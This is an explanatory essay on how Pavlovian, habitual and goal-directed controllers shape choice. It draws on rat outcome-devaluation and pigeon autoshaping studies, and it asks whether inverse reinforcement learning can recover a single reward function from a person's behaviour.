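# Pavlovian, Habitual and Goal-Directed Control, and Whether a Person's Behaviour Reveals One Reward Function

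## What it would mean for a person to have one reward function

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error to choose the actions that bring them the most reward over time. Psychologists and neuroscientists use its mathematics to describe how people and animals choose, and many of their theories include three controllers, which are brain processes that propose or drive actions. The goal-directed controller works out an action's consequences and what they are currently worth. The habitual controller repeats an action because it succeeded before or because the person has done it many times. The Pavlovian controller triggers built-in responses, such as approach and withdrawal, to things that predict good or bad events, whether or not the response helps. *Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) describes a common way to model how the controllers combine, by adding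 up the value each assigns to an action and making actions with higher totals more likely. Behaviour with three sources might not express a single standard of good and bad, and even if it did, an observer might not be able to identify that standard.

A person is sitting on a sofa after a large dinner, with a bowl of crisps within reach. They sincerely say they have had enough and want no more. A minute later they reach into the bowl again. Their words and their actions suggest different answers about what they want.

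Psychologists study a laboratory version of this case, called outcome devaluation. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which volunteers learn to press keys for two different snacks, eat one of the snacks until it loses its appeal, and then get the chance to press again. The test is whether they stop pressing for the snack they have gone off. In two of the studies most volunteers did not adjust their pressing, and the researchers who ran them took this as a sign of habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspect that many of these volunteers still wanted the food, perhaps to save for later, since nobody was going to make them eat it on the spot. The same key presses could also have come from volunteers who thought that earning more snacks counted as a better performance, who had stopped eating before they were full because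 they feared being judged, or who were bored.

### The terms, applied to the crisps

A situation, which textbooks call a state, is everything about the circumstances that bears on the choice, such as whether the person is hungry and whether a bowl of crisps is in reach. An action is something the person can do there, such as reaching for the bowl or leaving it alone. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, measuring how good its immediate result is for the person. Crisps taste good now and may cause heartburn at midnight, but the reward for reaching covers only the taste.

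Value is the name for the total future reward that one can expect from a situation or an action. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the value of a situation $s$ as a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less. Term by term, it comes to

$$V_\pi(s) = \text{average of } \big(r_0 + \beta r_1 + \beta^2 r_2 + \beta^3 r_3 + \dots\big)$$

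where $r_0$ is the reward for the action taken now, in situation $s$, $r_1$ is the reward one step later, and so on. The average runs over whatever chance may bring, and $\beta$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose the taste is worth +2, the heartburn comes three steps later and is worth −5, and $\beta$ is 0.9. The heartburn then counts for 0.9³ × −5, or about −3.6, and reaching for the crisps has a reward of +2 but a value of about −1.6.

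The policy, $\pi$, is the full description of what the agent does in every situation it could meet, including those it never will. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines a planner as the procedure, with all its biases, that turns a reward function into a policy. One planner maximises reward perfectly, another maximises it with random slips, and a third judges each action by the reward it brought last month. A planner and a reward function that together produce the observed policy are a decomposition of that policy.

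One policy can have many decompositions. Suppose an observer has seen the person both hungry and full, reaching for the crisps each time. The following pairs all yield that behaviour. The numbers are illustrative, and leaving the bowl alone earns 0.

| Case | Reward for reaching when hungry | Reward for reaching when full | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting | +2 | +1 | Takes the action with the highest reward in the present situation |
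| Habit | +2 | −1 | Repeats whatever paid best on average over past evenings, nearly all of them hungry ones |
| Approach | +2 | −1 | Reaches for any food in sight |

In the Wanting case, the person likes crisps even on a full stomach. In the other two cases, they would be better off stopping, but their planner does not detect this.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Ng and Russell introduced it in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where the task was to extract a reward function from optimal behaviour. An observer who assumes that the person on the sofa acts optimally can accept only the Wanting row, and will conclude that the person enjoys crisps when full.

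A reward function is identifiable when no other reward function fits the available data equally well. This condition easily fails, even for a perfect maximiser. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with pointing out in 1998 that perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward function. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the causes of unidentifiability into two kinds.

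What Amin and Singh call representational unidentifiability is mostly a matter of units. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, changes no choice in any environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations express the same incentives as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh regard this ambiguity as superficial. They also use the term for an agent with a constant reward function, to whom everything is equally good. Any behaviour is consistent with such a reward function, so no amount of observation can rule it out.

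Experimental unidentifiability is the more serious kind. The behaviour seen so far would be optimal under two reward functions that really differ. Someone who always picks crisps over nothing might like them a little or a lot, and we can't tell which from that choice. A further experiment, such as offering chocolate alongside the crisps, can help, but this relies on Amin and Singh's assumption that the agent always acts optimally. When the planner is also unknown, as with the person on the sofa, the new behaviour can again be split into a planner and a reward function in several ways.

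### Fit, mechanism and evidence

The claim that a person's behaviour expresses one reward function can mean three things, and writers on the subject often confuse them. The fit claim is that some reward function fits the behaviour. The mechanism claim is that one reward function helped produce it. The evidence claim is that an observer can find out which reward function that was.

It is easy to construct a reward function that fits a person's behaviour. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a recipe that assigns a reward of 0 to the actions that count as right in each situation and −1 to all others. An agent that maximises this reward will take the actions given 0. If those actions are whatever the person actually does, the person on the sofa counts as a perfect maximiser, but so would a sleepwalker or a thermostat, because the reward function only restates the behaviour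 in numbers.

This has limits, but they weaken the fit claim less than one might expect. The same paper points out that no reward function of the standard kind, in which reward depends only on the present step, makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the *only* best policy. If mixing the three is best, then playing rock every time is just as good. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no reward function of this kind. The computer scientist Richard Sutton conjectured that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single reward signal, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions on goals under which this holds. These results matter a good deal to a designer who needs a reward function that brings about one task and nothing else. But the recipe still works for a person who does a definite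 thing in each situation, and if what they do depends on the past, one can count the past as part of the situation.

The mechanism claim implies that something in the person's brain or learning history scores outcomes as good or bad, and that these scores affect their choices. Unlike the fit claim, it therefore implies that if the reward changes and the planner stays the same, behaviour should change in the way that planner determines. If the crisps go rancid, the person in the Wanting case stops as soon as they know. In the Habit case they carry on until enough bad mouthfuls have lowered the average. In the Approach case they keep reaching however bad the crisps get. The reward function in the Approach row fits the behaviour but has no part in producing it.

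"Took part in" is deliberately weaker than "alone determined", because the planner also contributes to behaviour, errors included. A person can therefore have exactly one reward function and pursue it badly. Overeating, dithering or taking a wrong turning does not by itself show that someone has several reward functions or none.

The evidence claim concerns what an observer can know. It depends on the mechanism claim, since nobody can discover which reward function produced the behaviour if none did. But the mechanism claim can be true when the evidence claim is false, because behaviour depends on both a planner and a reward function, and observing it need not identify either. Suppose that the Habit row is true of the person on the sofa, and that one reward function trained the habit. The mechanism claim is then true, but an observer who has only seen the hand go to the bowl cannot tell this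 person from the one who wants the crisps, so on that data the evidence claim is false. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) describes the same problem for controllers. One action may come from goal-directed control, from habit or from both, so its source is hard to infer from overt behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the stronger result that even an observer who knows the entire policy cannot determine the reward function without extra assumptions.

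How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants to do. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the data as the output of a process that starts from the true reward function and may give the same output for several others. If all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same policy, an observer who only needs a good policy can pick any of them. An observer can predict whether the person will eat crisps tomorrow on the same sofa without knowing which row of the table is right, but would need to know that to decide whether moving the bowl out of sight would be a kindness.

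### An algorithm for pursuing reward is not a reward function

A person could have three controllers and still have one reward function, because a controller is a way of choosing actions, while a reward function defines what those choices are meant to achieve.

Chess shows the difference between a reward function and the algorithm used to pursue it. The reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Drummond and Niv, in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, note that expert players rarely calculate many moves ahead in the middle of a game and rely instead on a trained sense of which positions are favourable, while near the end they work through all the relevant sequences. These are two different algorithms serving one reward function. Conversely, a single search program could play to win, lose or draw if only the rewards for the final positions were changed. Similarly,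 a person's capacity to plan can serve the pleasure of eating, the wish to be healthy or the wish to please a host.

Separating three controllers in a brain scan or an experiment does not show how many reward functions a person has, and proof that the brain has only one controller would not show that either. Drummond and Niv hold that the habitual and goal-directed controllers both serve a person's best interests and differ in their algorithms. This claim goes beyond the finding that there are two controllers, so it needs its own evidence.

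### Who asks, and why

Neuroscientists face this question when they model choice, because the value an animal or person seems to place on something often changes with how the experimenter measures it. *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* attributes this to incompatible decision-making systems that drive behaviour at different times. A researcher who reports "the value of the snack to this subject" therefore needs to know whether a single such value exists.

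Economists use inferred preferences to judge whether policies make people better off. In the revealed preference tradition, they infer what people want from what they choose, assuming that people choose rationally. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been among the highest in the world. Gillingham and colleagues inferred car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax, then computed what would happen under others. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off while raising revenue and cutting carbon dioxide emissions. "Better off" here means better off by the inferred reward function. If some of the observed behaviour was habitual, the welfare figure partly measures habit. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that revealed preference is often a tolerable approximation,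 but add that failing to reach an achievable goal does not show that a person wanted to fail.

AI researchers ask whether a person has one reward function because they want machines to learn what people value, and nobody knows how to write that down. Even scrambling an egg has no obvious reward function. Inferring one from demonstrations can work at scale. Rawat and Rust describe a model of route preferences, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, that improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. But Drummond and Niv give the example of a driver who, deep in conversation, turns off towards an old address out of habit. A system that treats every trip as evidence of preference would count that turn as a preference for the old road.

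The proposed answers do not all address the same one of the three claims. One view is that all three controllers share one reward function but compute its consequences differently. Others hold that the controllers have separate reward functions, or that some controllers, especially the habitual one, have none. Another view is that a reward function may well exist but behaviour cannot reveal it. Opponents reply that an observer can recover it given the right assumptions about how the person plans and makes mistakes. Some of these views are compatible. For example, a single reward function could drive all three controllers even if no amount of observation could reveal it.

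## How the Pavlovian, habitual and goal-directed controllers choose

Much of what psychologists know about the three controllers comes from experiments on hungry animals. In the standard experiment, a rat presses a lever, food drops into a tray, and the rat walks over and eats it. Daw uses cheese as the food in *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search*. The rat might press because it expects cheese and wants some (goal-directed control), or because pressing has been rewarded before (habitual control). If the lever always lights up before food arrives, the rat might go to it for that reason alone, whatever pressing does (Pavlovian control). Modellers have written an algorithm for each kind of control, and the algorithms predict different behaviour when the cheese goes bad or when pressing stops producing it.

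### Goal-directed control

The goal-directed controller uses a model of its surroundings, so modellers call it model-based. A transition function, $T(s,a,s')$, gives the probability that action $a$ in situation $s$ leads to situation $s'$, for example that a press brings cheese into the tray. The controller also needs the reward function, $r(s,a)$. Learning these is the easy part, according to Daw, because the rat only has to track what immediately follows what and how good it was. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) simulated such a learner in the lever task. It began by treating every transition as equally likely, and after 50 rewards it gave high probability to the transitions that actually occur.

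The hard part comes at the moment of choice, when the controller has to string these single steps together. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and choosing as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The sum runs over every situation $s'$ that might come next. For each one, the controller takes the value of the best action available there and multiplies it by the probability of ending up there. The discount factor $\beta$ then shrinks the total, because it lies a step in the future. (Daw attaches rewards to situations instead of actions, which makes no difference here.)

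Since $Q$ appears on both sides, the controller has to value later actions before earlier ones. Suppose eating a piece of cheese has a reward of +1, everything else has a reward of 0, and $\beta$ is 1. Once there is cheese in the tray, going to the tray is worth 1 and pressing again is worth 0, so the best action is worth 1. When the tray is still empty, a press is certain to bring cheese, so pressing is worth 0 + 1 = 1. Going to the empty tray is worth 0, so the rat should press. If the rat then eats cheese until it wants no more, another piece has a reward of 0, and the same calculation gives pressing a value of 0 without the rat having to press even once.

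Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe an experiment in which rats' choices followed their present need. Thirsty rats learned to press a lever, some for water and others for a salt solution. The experimenters then deprived both groups of salt and let them press again, though the lever no longer delivered anything. The rats that had earned salt solution pressed more avidly. Salt had been of no particular use to them during training, so the difference could not come from how rewarding pressing had been. They must have learned that the lever produced something salty, and used that knowledge once they needed salt.

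Rats also show signs of the search itself. They sometimes hesitate at a fork in a maze and look back and forth, and the ones that do this more are better learners. They do it less as they get to know the maze. Some cells in the hippocampus, a brain structure that matters for memory and navigation, fire when the rat is at a particular place. At a fork, the cells for places further ahead can fire in sequence, and these sequences correlate with the path the rat eventually takes.

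The number of paths to search grows quickly with the number of steps. If every step offers two actions, ten steps make 1,024 paths. An animal can follow only some of them, and the values it computes become less accurate as it skips more paths.

### Habitual control

The habitual controller avoids the search by storing the answer. For each action in each situation it keeps a cached value, a single number that estimates the total future reward, and it corrects this number after each experience. Modellers call this model-free learning, because neither $T$ nor $r$ has any place in it. The correction depends on a prediction error, $\delta$:

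$$\delta = r + \beta \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\delta$$

Here $r$ is the reward the rat received, and $\eta$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The error is positive when the outcome is better than the stored estimate. Ideally the update would use all the reward that eventually follows an action, but waiting for it could take forever. The controller instead uses its stored estimate for the next step as a stand-in, which modellers call bootstrapping.

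With bootstrapping, learning spreads backwards slowly from the reward to earlier actions. Suppose the learning rate is 0.2 and all cached values start at 0. On the first trial the rat presses, goes to the tray and eats the cheese there. The error at the tray is 1, so the cached value of going to the tray rises to 0.2. The cached value of pressing stays at 0, because going to the tray still had a value of 0 when the rat pressed. On the second trial the value of pressing rises to 0.04 and that of going to the tray to 0.36. On the third they reach about 0.10 and 0.49. With enough trials both approach 1.

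The prediction error is one of the better-supported ideas in neuroscience. Dopamine neurons fire in short bursts that closely resemble it. Early in training they respond to the reward, and later they respond to whatever predicts it, as expected if the reward is no longer a surprise.

Once the cached values are in place, choosing takes almost no computation, since the controller only has to compare stored numbers. But a cached value doesn't record which reward produced it, so a value of 1 learned from cheese is the same as a value of 1 learned from sugar water. If the cheese becomes poisonous, the cached value of pressing therefore stays the same until the rat presses and then gets the bad cheese. As Daw and colleagues point out, this holds even when the animal knows about the poison, say because it ate the cheese in its home cage and fell ill. If eating the bad cheese has a reward of −1 and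 we treat pressing and eating as a single action, a learning rate of 0.2 takes the cached value from 1 to 0.6, then 0.28, 0.02 and −0.18. The rat is poisoned four times before pressing looks worse than doing nothing.

An older theory explains habit without values. Edward Thorndike's Law of Effect, from 1911, holds that when reward follows a response, the link between the stimulus and that response gets stronger. A rat rewarded for pressing a lever therefore becomes more likely to press the lever when it sees it. Like cached values, these links do not adjust by themselves when the food changes. Some current algorithms also store a preferred action directly, without estimating its value.

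### Outcome devaluation in rats

Outcome devaluation uses this difference. Drummond and Niv trace the logic to a disagreement between Thorndike and Edward Tolman, who thought that animals learn what their actions lead to. If Tolman was right, a rat should press the lever less once it no longer wants the food, whereas if Thorndike was right, it should keep pressing as much as before.

With rats, experimenters make the food less valuable to the animal after training, either by feeding it its fill or by making it ill after it eats the food. They then give the rat the lever again but deliver no food. They must withhold the food because a rat that pressed and tasted it could immediately correct its cached value of pressing. Pressing without reward also lowers that cached value, but it should do so equally in rats that still value the food, so the experimenters compare the two groups.

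Rats behave in both ways, depending on how long they trained and which parts of their brains are intact. The table combines the results that Daw and colleagues review with those in Dolan and Dayan. The striatum lies deep in the forebrain. Its dorsomedial part is the upper inner region, and its dorsolateral part is the upper outer region. The prelimbic and infralimbic cortex are areas of the rat's prefrontal cortex.

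| Training | Brain | Does the rat press less for spoiled food? |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate, one action and one food | Intact | Yes |
| Extensive, one action and one food | Intact | No |
| Extensive, two actions and two foods | Intact | Yes |
| Extensive, one action and one food | Dorsolateral striatum damaged | Yes |
| Moderate, one action and one food | Dorsomedial striatum damaged | No |
| Moderate, one action and one food | Prelimbic cortex damaged | No |
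| Extensive, one action and one food | Infralimbic cortex damaged | Yes |

The usual interpretation is that behaviour starts out goal-directed and becomes habitual with practice, and that the two controllers depend on different circuits. Continued pressing alone doesn't show whether a rat has learned that the food is bad. But when researchers inactivate the infralimbic cortex in extensively trained rats, the rats go back to pressing less for spoiled food, so they probably already knew that the food was bad and what pressing led to.

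Damage to prelimbic cortex affects a rat's sensitivity to devaluation only if it occurs before training, which suggests that the area helps the rat learn what pressing leads to but is not needed to use that knowledge later. Going to the food tray, which is one step closer to the food than pressing, stays sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Daw and colleagues concede that the evidence for this is weaker, because the effect in the experiment they rely on was significant only after pooling several groups of rats.

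A related test leaves the food unchanged but makes it equally available whether or not the rat presses. Under goal-directed control, pressing should decline because it no longer affects whether the rat gets food. Damage to prelimbic cortex also abolishes this adjustment.

### Pavlovian control

The Pavlovian controller combines a learned prediction with a response that the animal did not learn. The prediction, $v$, estimates how much reward a situation or a signal will bring. It follows an error-correcting rule much like the habitual controller's:

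$$v \leftarrow v + \eta\,(r - v)$$

But $v$ belongs to the signal, not to any action. A high $v$ triggers whatever response evolution has attached to a coming reward, usually approach and then eating or pecking. Signals of harm trigger withdrawal, freezing or sometimes attack. The calculation does not include how the response affects the outcome. The prediction may come from planning or from a cache, but the response is fixed either way.

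In an experiment Brown and Jenkins reported in 1968, a small disc on the wall, called a key, lit up shortly before grain arrived. The grain came whatever the pigeon did. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* reports that 68 of the 70 birds pecked the key within 160 trials, most for the first time between trials 20 and 40. This procedure establishes pecking faster than giving food only when the bird pecks does.

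Little of this response depends on experience. Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, force-fed chicks so that they never had a chance to approach or peck at food or water. The chicks still approached a lit key that signalled food or water, and directed their species' feeding or drinking movements at it. They did not do so when the key signalled sand.

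If the response doesn't depend on its effects, it should persist even when it does harm. Williams and Williams tested this in 1969 by changing the pigeon experiment so that pecking the lit key turned off the light and cancelled the food. Most of the birds kept pecking, though less than before, and lost a good deal of food. Reward for pecking can't have kept them going, because no peck was ever followed by food. *Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons By A Food Avoidance* (1973) reports a similar experiment in which one key colour came before food and another before an electric shock, and a peck would cancel either. The pigeons pecked the food key, so they lost the food, and left the shock key alone, so they got shocks they could have avoided.

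Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, built a model of the Williams and Williams schedule. A habitual controller caches one value for withholding the peck, $q_w$, and one for pecking, $q_p$. The Pavlovian controller keeps the prediction $v$, here the average food per trial, and counts it in favour of pecking only. A Pavlovian weight $k$, between 0 and 1, sets its share of the decision, and the habitual controller has the rest. The model turns the resulting difference, $D$, into a probability with a softmax, a rule that makes the action with the higher score more likely without making it certain:

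$$D = (1-k)(q_w - q_p) - k\,v \qquad\qquad P(\text{withhold}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu D}}$$

The slope $\mu$ sets how strongly the scores affect the choice. At 0 the bird is equally likely to take either action, and at high values it almost always takes the action with the higher score. Dayan and colleagues set $\mu$ to 5.

Withholding always brings food and pecking never does, so with practice $q_w$ approaches 1 and $q_p$ approaches 0. A bird with no Pavlovian pull would then withhold on 99% of trials. With $k$ at 0.2, the bird settles at about 95%. With $k$ at 0.8, it settles just below 40%, even though its cached value for pecking is close to 0. With $k$ at 2/3, it settles at exactly 50%, whatever the slope.

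The model also explains why the birds neither stop pecking nor peck every time. Each peck cancels a meal, which lowers $v$ and weakens the urge to peck. The bird then pecks less often, eats more, and $v$ rises again. Behaviour settles where the two effects balance. A Pavlovian urge could therefore produce the pecking that Williams and Williams saw, but the modellers chose the two weights for illustration rather than estimating them from birds.

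A later experiment by Sanabria and colleagues, with a slightly different procedure, found much less of this self-defeating pecking. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, suggest that pigeons differ, as rats do. When a lever signals food, some rats go to the lever and others go to where the food will appear. Their model reproduces the 1969 results with a high weight on the controller that is drawn to signals, and the later results with a low weight. They tuned the weights by hand and sought only a qualitative match, so individual differences and the change in procedure both remain possible explanations. The model also reproduces the finding that pigeons that could not stop pecking would shift their pecks to a second, harmless key if one was available, which is hard to explain as a simple failure to learn.

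Walking towards food can fail in the same way. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, put hungry chicks, a few days old, in a straight alley with a food cup that moved when they did. For half the chicks, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far. A chick that took a 5 cm step towards the cup ended up 5 cm further from it, and could reach the food only by walking away, which brought the cup closer. For the other half, the cup moved half as far as the chick, so approaching worked but took longer.

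Over 100 trials, the chicks that had to walk away reached the food 35% of the time when the cup alone moved, and 22% of the time when everything they could see moved with it. The other chicks reached it 99% and 94% of the time. With the machinery switched off, all the groups succeeded almost every time, so the first group had no general trouble with walking or alleys. Some chicks in the first group got worse with practice. They learned to go to the right spot, but began turning towards the cup a little too early and chased it away. One chick did well by keeping its eyes off the cup. It sidestepped along the alley while looking at a piece of glittering tape on the wall, and lowered its head when the tape was straight in front of it.

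Dayan and colleagues read this as Pavlovian approach overriding what the chick needed to do. Hershberger thought instead that a chick doesn't control its leg muscles directly. In his view, it selects something to approach, and its legs automatically do whatever normally makes that thing look bigger, which in this alley made it look smaller. The success rates fit both accounts. The pigeons are better evidence for a Pavlovian controller, since they only had to leave the key alone.

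Pavlovian urges also seem to grow with training. In 1961 Keller and Marian Breland described animals that learned to drop an object into a chute for food, did it well for a while, and then became unable to let go. Dayan and colleagues suggest that the urges have more influence over habits than over plans, because planning ahead would take the lost meal into account, while a habit's cached value doesn't include specific outcomes. The urges would therefore gain influence as habits replace plans. They propose testing this by damaging the brain areas that support each kind of control to see whether the misbehaviour changes.

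### Settling disagreements by certainty

When the cheese is spoiled, the goal-directed controller favours leaving the lever alone and the habitual controller favours pressing it. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain follows the controller with the more certain estimate. In their model, each controller holds a spread of possible values for an action, and the variance of that spread measures uncertainty about the action's value, not how risky the action is. If a lever delivers food at random half the time, and the rat has learned that the rate is exactly one half, the value of pressing it is certain.

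The goal-directed and habitual controllers start out equally uncertain. Both gradually discount old experience because the world may change, so their uncertainty never falls to zero. One rewarded trial immediately improves the goal-directed estimates for every action that leads to the reward. Cached values take longer to learn, and the value of pressing rose only to 0.04 on the second trial. Planning therefore has the advantage while experience is scarce. But each step of the search adds some error because the search is approximate, while reading out a stored value adds almost none.

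These two differences are enough to reproduce most of the rat results. In simulations with one lever and one food, planning controlled lever pressing early on, and the cached value took over with extensive training. Planning kept control of going to the food tray throughout, which needs one less step of search. With two actions and two foods, the same amount of experience is spread over more possibilities, so there is less data on each and planning keeps control of lever pressing as well.

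Daw and colleagues built their model after the rat results were published, and they aimed to reproduce the overall pattern without fitting response rates. New predictions are a harder test, and one of the model's contradicts the standard account. Some actions become sensitive to devaluation only after the rat has tasted the food in its devalued state. The usual explanation is that the goal-directed controller has to learn the food's new value. Daw and colleagues think that tasting the food makes the goal-directed estimate more certain, so that it controls the action in place of the cached value. If so, rats whose habitual controller no longer works should be sensitive to devaluation without tasting the food. There is little direct evidence of where in the brain the certainty of the two estimates is compared. Infralimbic cortex is one candidate, because it is outside the classic habit circuit,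 yet disabling it restores goal-directed control.

The controllers may also work together. The goal-directed controller can search a few steps ahead and then use the habitual controller's cached values for everything beyond, stopping when further search isn't worthwhile. When rats rest or sleep, cells in the hippocampus replay sequences of places, and Dolan and Dayan report a suggestion that the goal-directed controller uses this replay to train the habitual one. The cached value for pressing the lever won't reflect a change in the cheese until something updates it, but enough replay could lower that value without another press.

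### Poisoned cheese with numbers

In the model of Daw and colleagues, one controller or the other determines an action's value. They mention a weighted average as an alternative, and many models use one. The mixture weight $w$ is the goal-directed controller's share, and the habitual controller has the remaining $1-w$:

$$Q_{\text{net}}(a) = w\,Q_{\text{planned}}(a) + (1-w)\,Q_{\text{cached}}(a)$$

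A softmax then turns the net values into probabilities, as it did for the pigeons:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\mu\,Q_{\text{net}}(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\mu\,Q_{\text{net}}(b)}}$$

Dolan and Dayan report that a mixture of habitual and goal-directed control best explained people's choices in a task designed to tell the two apart.

Suppose that cheese was worth +1 to the rat throughout training, and that the rat has since learned, away from the lever, that the cheese is now poisoned and worth −1. Doing nothing is worth 0. Treat pressing and eating as one action, so that the rat can't press and then leave the cheese in the tray. The planned value of pressing is −1 and the cached value is still +1. With $w$ at 0.3, the net value of pressing is

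$$0.3 \times (-1) + 0.7 \times (+1) = 0.4$$

With a softmax slope of 3, the probability of pressing is

$$P(\text{press}) = \frac{e^{3 \times 0.4}}{e^{3 \times 0.4} + e^{0}} = \frac{3.32}{4.32} \approx 0.77$$

Before the poisoning both controllers put pressing at +1, and the rat pressed 95% of the time. It now presses 77% of the time for something that it knows will make it ill. The mixture weight makes a large difference:

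| Goal-directed share, $w$ | Net value of pressing | Probability of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 77% |
| 0 | +1 | 95% |

The rat with $w$ at 0.3 gets an average reward of −0.77 per chance to press, while a rat that only planned would get −0.05. If the lever really delivers poisoned cheese, the rat soon learns to press less. With a learning rate of 0.2, the first bad piece lowers the cached value to 0.6 and the probability of pressing to 59%, and the second lowers them to 0.28 and 42%. In a devaluation test no cheese comes out, so the experimenter sees the rat before any of this correction has happened.

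## The view that one reward lies behind all three controllers

In the rat with the poisoned cheese, the goal-directed controller gives pressing a low value and the habitual controller gives it a high one. One reward function produced both values, and they differ only because the habitual controller's cached value is out of date.

*The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes a 2011 chapter by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan that applies this idea to all three controllers. Dayan writes that the controllers can choose quite differently even if they share "a single, Platonic, utility function for outcomes". A utility function is the economists' counterpart of a reward function, and "Platonic" here means an ideal standard rather than any controller's estimate of it. The goal-directed controller comes closest to choosing by that standard. The habitual controller departs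 from it when its cached values are out of date. The Pavlovian controller's responses suited the conditions in which they evolved but can be disastrous in a particular experiment.

Dayan claims only that the controllers could clash even if they shared a reward function, not that they share one. So a clash between a person's plans and their habits is not in itself evidence of two reward functions. Nor is temptation, which Dayan (2021) discusses in similar terms in *When will's wont wants wanting*.

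Experimenters could check whether the habitual and goal-directed controllers share a reward function by repeatedly giving the rat poisoned cheese. If the controllers share one, the rat's cached value for the cheese should fall to match its planned value. With a learning rate of 0.2, the cached value would go from +1 to about −0.79 after ten pieces and −0.98 after twenty. If the habitual controller had its own reward function, on which this cheese was still a treat, the cached value would never reach the planned value.

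The Pavlovian controller does not adjust its responses to reward as the other two do. A pigeon's prediction of food depends on the same reward as the rest of its behaviour, but no amount of lost food corrects the pecking that the prediction triggers. The peck can be said to serve that reward only in the sense that pecking at signs of food gets pigeons food in most of the places where they live.

### Why a reward-maximiser would rely on habit

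Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, argue that a brain with one reward function would often use cached values, even though they can go out of date, because planning takes time in which the animal could be earning rewards.

In their model, the habitual controller stores a spread of possible values for each action. Let $\hat Q(a_1)$ be the average value of the action that looks best and $\hat Q(a_2)$ that of the runner-up. Finding out that an action $a$ is really worth $x$ only helps if it changes the choice, so the gain is

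$$\text{Gain}_a(x) = \begin{cases} x - \hat Q(a_1) & \text{if } a \text{ is not } a_1 \text{ and } x > \hat Q(a_1) \\ \hat Q(a_2) - x & \text{if } a \text{ is } a_1 \text{ and } x < \hat Q(a_2) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The top line covers an action that turns out to beat the favourite, and the middle line covers a favourite that turns out to be worse than the runner-up. The average gain over the spread is the value of perfect information, $\text{VPI}(a)$. The goal-directed controller works out an action's value only if

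$$\text{VPI}(a) > \bar R\,\tau$$

where $\tau$ is the time that planning takes and $\bar R$ is the reward per unit of time that the animal has recently been earning. For any action that fails this test, the animal uses the average cached value.

Suppose a rat has a left lever with a cached value of exactly 1, and a right lever that is equally likely to be worth 0.4 or 1.2. The right lever averages 0.8, so the rat would choose the left one out of habit. If planning showed that the right lever was worth 1.2, the rat would switch and gain 0.2. If it was worth 0.4, the rat would stay with the left lever and gain nothing. The value of perfect information is therefore 0.1. If planning takes two seconds and the rat has been earning 0.03 a second, it gives up 0.06 by planning, which is less than 0.1, so planning is worthwhile. If it has been earning 0.1 a second, it gives up 0.2, and planning is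 not worthwhile. After long training the rat may have narrowed the right lever's value down to between 0.75 and 0.85. Planning would then gain it nothing, because no value in that range would change the choice.

In simulations this rule reproduces the rats' behaviour after devaluation. Rats with two equally good options stay sensitive because the two spreads always overlap, so it is worth checking which option is better. The uncertainty model of Daw and colleagues gives these results too, but the model of Keramati and colleagues also accounts for reaction times, which get longer when there are more options to evaluate.

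They prove that the rule comes close to maximising total reward, provided that planning reveals the true values. They also admit that it can go wrong. The habitual controller supplies all the information for $\text{VPI}$, so news that reaches only the goal-directed controller, such as a spoken instruction, does not affect the decision whether to plan. This happens with the poisoned rat, whose cached value for pressing is as precise as ever, so the rule leaves the decision to habit just when planning would help.

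The defence of habit is that this happens rarely enough to be worth it. Suppose planning reduces reward by 0.06 per choice, as above, and the cheese goes bad once in 1,000 choices. A rat that plans every time loses 60 over those 1,000 choices. A rat that follows its habit eats four bad pieces before its cached value drops below zero, and so loses 4. Planning every time would be better only if the cheese went bad more than about once in every 67 choices. Psychologists use the term resource rationality for the standard that the best way to choose is the one that earns the most reward after subtracting the reward lost by thinking. By this standard, following a habit can maximise reward even though it leads to some bad actions.

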